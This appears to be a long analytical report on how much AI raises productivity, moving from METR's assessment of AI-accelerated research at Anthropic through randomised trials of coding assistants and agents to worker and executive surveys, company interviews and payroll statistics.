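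When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Until it is clear which explanation is right, 1.9 describes Anthropic's index better than it describes AI progress in general.

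METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the rate went from 1 to 1.9, on a simple reading AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

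This fits Kwa's estimate fairly well. With Redwood's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast. But METR's range is too wide to confirm any particular estimate. If AI's help to staff caused the whole acceleration, research going 1.3 times as fast would need an uplift of 1.6, and research going three times as fast would need more than seven. Redwood's sceptical guess is just below that range of uplifts, and the fourfold gain staff reported for Mythos is well inside it.

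Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz points out, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either. These sceptics changed their minds after seeing the data, which is some evidence in itself and matters because readers can't examine most of what persuaded them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not report what they showed. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

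METR's independence had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions, but it still published the criticism.

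Anthropic's public wording shows why outside access helps. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but someone who read only that wording might have imagined a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

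The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

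### Faster research is not higher productivity

METR measured how fast something improves, not the level of productivity, so its result doesn't show that productivity at Anthropic doubled or give us reason to ask when other companies will double theirs. Suppose a bakery chain finds ways to make 2% more bread per worker each year. If it starts improving twice as fast, it makes 4% more per worker each year. After one year, each worker makes only about 2% more bread than they otherwise would have, whereas doubled productivity would mean twice as much.

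The benchmark index METR used is also not divided by the number of workers, which is the first step in any productivity figure. If the number of researchers had tripled along with the rest of the company while progress became twice as fast, progress per researcher would have fallen by a third. This probably didn't happen, because many of the new staff don't do research and METR looked at headcount before crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

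The index also doesn't measure economic value. Nobody knows how much a rise in benchmark scores is worth to a hospital or a haulage company, and the first few points may be worth more or less than the next few. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Researchers who train models can often score the result automatically the same night, whereas a teacher who tries a new way of explaining fractions may have to wait until the summer exams, and even then won't know whether the explanation made the difference.

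Faster research at Anthropic will affect these workplaces mainly by giving them better models sooner. How much they gain from those models is a separate question. The best evidence on it inside the labs comes from the labs' lawyers and accounts staff, because these employees' work would change least if they moved to another company.

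## Controlled experiments

Wilmers and colleagues could not rule out that Anthropic's engineers adopted agents just as they started large projects. A randomised trial randomly assigns who gets the tool, so engineers with large projects end up in both groups, as do those who love AI and those who distrust it. With enough people, the groups are alike in everything except the tool. If one group then gets more done by a margin that chance is unlikely to produce, the tool caused the difference.

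Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them comparable with people outside the trial. A trial on 50 students can fairly estimate one tool's effect on their performance in one task, but it may poorly predict a newer tool's effect on a nurse's work.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of the METR experiment in which developers misjudged their own speed. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

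Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were set beforehand, using AI to split a job into smaller pieces or produce more lines of code couldn't improve the result. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

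Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes of the slowdown but call this part of their analysis speculative. They also say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

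### How fast people felt

Almost everyone expected the opposite result. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some from frontier labs, to predict the outcome. The table gives the forecasts and the actual result in minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
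| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and doing the tasks barely changed their minds about it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster than it was.

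A developer who thinks AI has cut her time by 20% believes she is 1.25 times as fast. If her tasks actually take 19% longer, she is 0.84 times as fast, so she overestimates her speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's engineers had overestimated by the same factor in August 2025, their reported 50% gain would actually have been roughly zero. The same correction would reduce the fourfold gain from Mythos to about 2.7-fold.

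There is no good reason to think the factor is the same at Anthropic. Its engineers could choose which tasks to give Claude, and they estimated how much they got done, not how long a fixed task took. But the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge work they have just finished by that much.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

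METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing cost them less. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

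Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial measures a time saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%, though the gain in value would be smaller if she would never have done the two long tasks by hand.

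Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, again hiding some of the gain. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models cause "material acceleration", while the detailed account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown. These statements are compatible because METR is more confident that AI now speeds developers up than it is about any estimate of how much, and it bases that confidence partly on conversations with the participants.

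A blogger's reanalysis gives METR some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all submitted tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell, at least roughly, where AI would help, and the tasks they held back because they expected it to help probably had larger gains. Even so, the highest estimated speed-up for any developer was only 25% on the tasks in the data. A fourfold gain like the one Anthropic's staff reported would have to come from the missing tasks, from working on several tasks at once, or from newer models.

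METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. A lab would find it even harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. It could avoid this problem by giving a new tool to randomly chosen teams first, but that would measure only what the new tool adds, not AI's total contribution.

### Autocomplete at Microsoft, Accenture and Google

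The largest trials in software tested much simpler tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviews all examined code completion or chat assistants. The figures from these studies are outdated as estimates of what AI can do but still useful for comparing different kinds of workers.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, these companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week (each a set of code changes that a colleague reviews). The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between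 6% and 46%. Of the three companies' separate estimates, only Microsoft's, 27%, was clearly above zero.

The 26% gain applies to developers who used Copilot, not to everyone offered it. For example, if offering a tool raises a group's output by 10%, but only 40% of the group use it, the users must have gained 25% on average, provided the offer did nothing for the others. An employer buying the tool for the whole group should expect a 10% gain. About 30 to 40% of the developers never tried Copilot, even though it worked inside the software they already used.

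At Microsoft, newer employees among the developers increased their output by 27 to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13% for longer-serving ones. This is consistent with novices gaining more, but the difference was not statistically significant. More of the longer-serving developers had also stopped using Copilot after trying it. The groups were split by time at Microsoft, with a cutoff somewhere between two and four years, so the newer group probably included experienced programmers who had changed employers.

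Google's trial involved people much like a frontier lab's staff. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to add a logging service to code they hadn't seen before. Half of them could use Google's internal AI tools, which weren't available outside the company. Engineers with the tools took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for factors such as seniority, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the tools reduced the time taken by 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

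Senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the difference was so small compared with the noise that it is hardly evidence. Engineers who code for at least five hours a day also seemed to gain more than those who code less. The evidence for this was stronger, but the difference could also be due to chance.

Google's engineers got faster on unfamiliar code, while METR's developers got slower on projects they had worked on for years. The tools were different, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. But METR also found that its developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better. The experts who gain least may be those who know a particular program well, rather than those who program well in general.

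Such studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developers' productivity, ten of them randomised. Nine measured time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Some results differ only in how they are expressed. Taking 21% less time means doing about 27% more work per hour, which is close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found. But the two figures match only if engineers spend the saved time on more of the same work.

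### Novices on standard tasks

The best-known evidence that novices gain more comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose company introduced a chat assistant in stages. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This was not a randomised trial, so the result holds only if the company's choice of who got the assistant first did not affect output.

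A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found much the same pattern. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Support workers with access to it were faster and got better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem. Workers with the lowest ratings before the trial improved the most. Among those in the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. These workers were handling several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each one.

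*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compares people by education instead of experience. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). With it, the gap shrank to 0.14, because those with less education gained 1.24 and those with more gained 0.83.

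The gap widened to 0.20 when participants then answered questions without AI, so most of the levelling depended on having the tool. Those with less education still did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. More educated participants used AI somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

Novices tend to make larger percentage gains than experts on standard tasks because AI can bring everyone to about the same level. Suppose a novice takes 60 minutes to answer a complaint and an expert takes 30. If both can correct an AI draft in 20 minutes, the novice becomes three times as fast and the expert only 1.5 times as fast. Someone who measured only the expert would greatly underestimate the novice's gain.

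### Where stronger workers gain more

Some studies find that AI helps weaker workers most, but others find larger gains among stronger ones. According to Cruces and colleagues, an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser found no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, the more able participants gained more from AI. Non-experimental records of more than 160,000 software developers also show gains mainly among the experienced ones.

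An entrepreneur who asks an AI for advice still has to decide which suggestions fit the business, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right. A support worker can follow a company procedure and usually sees quickly whether a reply has solved the problem. AI may therefore help novices most on tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise, and experts most where it is hard to recognise.

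A trial that measures success by counting finished tasks can hide this difference. If novices check less, they will finish more tasks, and the ones they get wrong will count as productivity. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, so careless work probably doesn't explain the increase there. At Accenture, however, a smaller share of developers' attempts to compile their code succeeded.

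### Trials of agents

An agent does more of the work, so its user spends less time producing and more time supervising. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students who had to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets.

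Students with the agent finished faster, and their websites met more of the requirements. Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming did better, while agent users did equally well regardless of prior knowledge. But agent users understood their own code much less, and prior knowledge still made a large difference to how well they understood it. When everyone had to add features without the agent, its users lost most of their advantage.

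The students worked from a complete list of requirements, which made a good result easy to recognise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work (2026)* used a harder task, without randomisation. Twenty professionals with varying experience in data science used the same agent on a company's hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left the test unfinished so they could break the problem down and examine the agent's work.

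Outside software, Alibaba has also tested an agent that talked to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 647 support workers in August 2024. The agent handled standardised requests, which made up less than 10% of chats, while a worker supervised and took over if necessary. Chats became shorter on average, but customers rated the ones the agent was allowed to handle much lower. When the agent met a problem it couldn't solve, a worker could usually step in without loss of quality. This worked less well once the customer was angry, partly because workers then made less effort.

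Workers with the agent also gave more attention to the chats it could not handle, and across all chats, service got faster with no material change in quality. A company would have had to check the agent's chats separately, as well as the average across all chats, to see both the unhappy customers and this benefit. Pay may partly explain the extra attention, because workers earned a bonus for quality only on the chats that the agent could not take.

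Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI agents*, randomly assigned 2,310 people to produce ads with either another person or an AI agent. Working with an agent increased productivity and made the ads better in some respects and worse in others.

Workplace trials of newer agents have begun. Researchers at Harvard Business School registered one for February 2026, titled *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*. It compares agents that a large company builds from local knowledge with a centrally built agent and with standard Microsoft tools. The registry entry has no results, but the comparison could show how much of the gain depends on adapting an agent to the workplace, which labs routinely do for themselves.

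### Which way a lab's figure errs

Most trials suggest that novices gain more from AI than experts do on short, standardised tasks with easily checked results. A lab's figure for such work probably understates what a less practised worker elsewhere could gain per task with an equally good tool. Anthropic's accounts payable staff, for instance, may process invoices so well by hand that AI saves them less than it would save a new clerk. The evidence that novices gain more is strongest in customer support and business writing, and weaker in programming.

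For longer work that people delegate to agents, a lab's figure is more likely to overstate what others gain. Suppose an agent analyses a company's sales but makes a subtle mistake. An expert who would have taken six hours by hand finds and corrects the mistake, finishing in three hours. A novice who would have taken ten hours accepts the analysis after one. The novice appears to have become ten times as fast, but has produced a wrong answer. The expert's doubled speed therefore poorly forecasts how much useful work the novice will do. This conclusion is tentative because only two of the studies above compare novices and experts using agents, and both are small.

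Skill with AI may matter separately from skill at the job, and lab staff are usually strong in both. Paradis and colleagues found no significant extra gain for engineers who used AI more often, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. On this evidence, outsiders wouldn't need long to match lab staff's skill with AI. But none of these trials measured how long people take to learn to run ten agents at once, which requires more practice than using AI to complete a line of code.

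Better models could change who gains most. If agents make fewer mistakes, the ability to catch mistakes matters less and novices gain more. But if people then give agents harder work, only experts may notice the remaining mistakes. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which the gap between workers can first narrow and later widen as AI improves, or the reverse. A lab's figure could therefore be too low for novices with one generation of models and too high with the next, even for the same task.

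## AI use and gains among other workers and firms

Trials measure how AI affects people who have been given a tool and a task. Many workers outside the labs have no suitable tool, and their employers haven't decided what AI use to allow. Surveys, interviews and official records show how much of the gain found in trials these workers get.

### Hours saved, by workers' own account

In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. Of the workers, 55% used AI for work less than once a month or never. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

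The typical worker therefore either didn't use AI regularly or saved less than an hour a week with it, though most users (33 of every 45) saved at least an hour.

More educated workers are much more likely to save time with AI, mostly because more of them use it. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI for work every month and 59% saved at least an hour a week. Among high school graduates, 30% used it every month and 20% saved at least an hour a week. The shares of users who saved that much time were therefore closer, at about 80% and 67%. Giving everyone the tools would probably close less of the gap than these figures suggest, because some non-users have jobs in which AI would save them little time.

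In information and technology, the industry closest to the labs' own, 74% of workers saved at least an hour a week. The share was 54% in banking and finance, 26% in health care and social assistance, and 20% in hospitality. Among users whose employer had formally trained them, 83% saved at least an hour, compared with 67% of other users, though employers may choose to train the people whose work suits AI best.

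The longest-running measure of the trend comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, they ask people who used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Non-users are counted as saving no time. In the first quarter of 2026, AI saved 2.16% of all working hours, up from 1.62% a year earlier. For the average worker, that is a rise from 39 minutes to 52 in a 40-hour week.

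The figures from Lazer and colleagues imply a larger saving. If 9% of workers each save at least eight hours a week, their savings average at least 0.72 hours across all workers. If those savings are 55% of the total, the average worker saves at least 1.3 hours, or 3.3% of a 40-hour week.

Some of the difference may be real growth between winter and summer, but the surveys also differ. Lazer and colleagues used an online panel that is not a random sample, although they weighted the answers to match the population. Bick and colleagues' highest answer option is "more than 4" hours, which groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves 20. In November 2024, a third of daily users already said they saved four hours or more, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). If heavy users have since gone from saving five hours to saving ten, the increase will not appear in the St. Louis series.

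Both surveys also have the weakness of those at the labs, because people have to imagine the week they would have had without AI.

### What executives report

Executives are further from the work, but they can see whether it brings in money. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 financial executives, mostly from November and December 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey, from about the same time, of almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

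Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. The table adds a survey of individuals from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) and a US Census Bureau figure that Yotzov and colleagues cite.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers, summer 2026 | Using AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
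| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18 to 64, 2025 | Using generative AI for any purpose | 54.6% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Firms, 2025 | Investing in AI | 59% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Using any AI technology | 69% |
| US Census Bureau | US firms, December 2025 | Using AI | about 18% |

Yotzov and colleagues suggest that the people who answer the Census survey are often not executives and may not know what their firm uses. But an executive might count a firm as a user because a few people in marketing have a chatbot. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them never used it. By the following August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

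Most firms used AI lightly, as their spending shows. The median firm in the study by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Among firms with fewer than 500 employees, the median was $12,500. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses that much computing in about 21 working days.

Of the firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% thought it was too immature, 36% said their staff were not trained to use it, and 36% had privacy concerns. Only 18% said it was too expensive. Better models should deal with the first objection, but they won't remove the need for training or the privacy concerns. Many of these firms were about to start investing anyway, as 85% of all firms expected to spend money on AI in 2026.

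Baslandze and colleagues measured the effect on productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the second from the first:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
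| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the implied gain is smaller than the reported gain mainly because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain they expected for 2026. That would fit a delay of about a year, but the 2026 figure was only a forecast by the same executives. The executives may have noticed that people were working faster without knowing whether customers would pay for the result. Technical workers surveyed by METR also reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

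At least three quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero in revenue per worker in 2025, while the firm at the 90th percentile had a gain of 3%. The answer options exaggerate this contrast because "little to no change" counted as zero and an increase of 1 to 5% counted as 3%, so many small gains could have been recorded as zero.

In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, which would add about 0.8% to output. They expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so most of the extra gain would have to come from firms that were already using it.

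Executives in both surveys have been good at forecasting their own firms' sales. That is some reason to trust their expectations, but it doesn't show that they can tell how much of a change in sales is due to AI. They also answered before the much stronger models of 2026 came out, and people who use AI for an hour and a half a week may be slow to notice what a new model can do. Anthropic's staff are better placed to notice that, but their forecasts are weaker in another way, because few of them deal with the things that slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital's procurement process.

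### Where the gains went at 58 companies

For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, publishers and trucking companies. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) notes that the economists chose the companies for variety and did not intend them to represent the economy.

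Most uses of AI helped companies do more, rather than do the same work with fewer people. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised output and 19% cut costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest.

Those last figures may be too low, because employees have a reason to hide the time they save. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The saved time benefits the employees, and a worker survey might pick it up, but the executive can't report it and it adds nothing to the company's output.

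The companies that gained most had often reorganised work. Some gave one person a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to bottlenecks that models couldn't handle, such as reviewing code or making strategic decisions. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where faster coding left people short of time to review and answer. This similarity is probably the study's best evidence that a lab's experience can forecast the kind of change elsewhere, although companies that buy Claude may also copy Anthropic's methods.

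*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of 58 companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a position that someone held. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise need. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent started checking documents against its rules. Huxiu adds that nine companies cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer support and legal services, so some of the jobs lost were at other firms and would not appear in the 58 companies' payroll records.

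Companies that pay for Claude and agree to talk to Anthropic probably gain more from AI than most. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026, and roughly 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. The 58 companies were more varied, but they included no business that had tried AI and given up, or had never seen a reason to try it. The finding that two thirds are hiring less therefore describes committed customers. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

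### Payroll records and productivity statistics

Administrative records don't rely on workers' memories or vendors' samples, but they usually don't show who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the Danish study that found no change in wages or hours, addressed this by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to monthly official records.

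Humlum and Vestergaard compared the earnings of chatbot users with those of similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The users earned more, but they already did before the launch, so comparing the two groups only in 2024 would overstate AI's effect. The estimated effect on earnings was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect above 2%. Even daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour per day of use earned no more as a result.

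Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Their employers may have gained from that, but the gain would not appear in pay or contracted hours. However, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who moved to a new occupation than for other Danish workers, although people who are keen to change jobs may also be keener to try new tools.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies used agents widely. Elbrønd (2026), in *The use of AI is increasing*, reports that professional use of generative AI in Denmark rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025. The study may therefore miss much of this growth.

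Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) provide more recent payroll data, from 25,000 US firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The difference is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations (about 12% in total by April 2026) and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed (about 7% in total).

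The Budget Lab at Yale University, by contrast, has found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, using the monthly survey of US households. A 2026 follow-up that accounted for other differences between occupations found the same. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study also found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, using a method that could have detected a rise of about one percentage point.

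These results are compatible because the youngest workers made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample. If 38% of them were in the most exposed jobs, the same share as for workers of all ages, a 12% fall would have removed only about 0.35% of total employment over three and a half years.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall. The Stanford lab's review cites one study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers that was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. In the interviews at the 58 companies, executives described junior posts they had decided not to fill, which suggests that AI is the reason in some cases.

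Anthropic's own hiring doesn't look like a leading indicator of young people's employment in the wider economy. The junior share of its new technical staff has dropped since early 2025, but Stanford's figure from ADP data shows that young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs was already falling by then. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure is a share of new hires, while Stanford's counts everyone employed.

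National productivity statistics show even less. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. After adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, it was only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). In calls with investors, about 95% of executives' sentences mentioning both AI and productivity were about future gains. US productivity growth had picked up on other official measures, but Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Kansas City Fed traced most of the improvement to a small set of industries.

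### How large gains fit with small totals

An invented workplace that roughly matches the survey by Lazer and colleagues shows how this can happen. It has 100 workers on 40-hour weeks:

| Workers | Hours saved by each | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 108 |
| 24 | 3.75 | 90 |
| 67 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.98 on average | 198 |

Each of the nine saves 30% of her week, which could transform her job. Together the 100 workers save 5% of their hours, and if they spend half of that time on useful work, the employer gains about 2.5%. An interviewer who met only the nine would hear about much larger gains than the employer's accounts would show.

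Real data also show smaller gains across the workforce than among AI users. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that generative AI users saved 5.4% of their work hours, which suggested a productivity gain of only 1.1% for the whole workforce.

When AI saves one worker time, it can also take time from others. Staff at one of the 58 companies complained about colleagues who sent the IT team seven pages of instructions written by Claude. If the sender saves an hour and ten recipients each spend six extra minutes working out what she meant, the company has saved no time overall. A survey of time savings would probably count the sender's hour but not the recipients' lost time, because respondents report how much time AI saves them, not how much they lose to other people's use of it.

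Productivity growth shows even less of the gain, because it reflects only the change in time savings from one year to the next. If AI saves a workforce 5% of its hours every year, it raises the level of productivity but adds nothing to its growth. In the St. Louis series, savings rose by 0.54 percentage points in the year to early 2026. If every saved hour had gone into work of average value, that would have raised output per hour by about 0.55%. This is close to the 0.6% that Baslandze and colleagues calculated from executives' answers for 2025. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one figure comes from workers and the other from finance departments. However, both are self-reports, and the workers' figure assumes that they spent all the saved time working.

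An effect of about half a percent is easy to miss in national statistics. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians revise the figures. The 0.07% growth in total factor productivity therefore doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since something else may have offset it. But a large gain across the economy, such as 5% in a single year, would be hard to reconcile with that figure.

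Firms still reorganising may also look less productive for a while, as some factories did when they electrified. This could hide some of AI's benefits, but a forecaster should not assume it does, because an AI project that will pay off in two years can look the same in this year's accounts as one that never will.

### What heavy users can and can't forecast

Because the heaviest users save most of the hours, tracking their savings is a good way to track the total. In the invented workplace, if the nine heaviest users start saving 15 hours each instead of 12, the total rises by 14%, but the typical worker still saves nothing.

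The total can also grow because more people become heavy users. If nine of the 67 who save nothing start saving 12 hours each, total savings rise from 5% of all hours to nearly 8%, even if existing heavy users save no more than before. A lab employs many heavy users, so it can show how much each one saves, but it can't show how many people elsewhere will become heavy users. The economy's gain depends just as much on that number. If Lazer and colleagues repeat their survey next summer, the change in the 9% may be more useful to a growth forecaster than another productivity figure from a lab.

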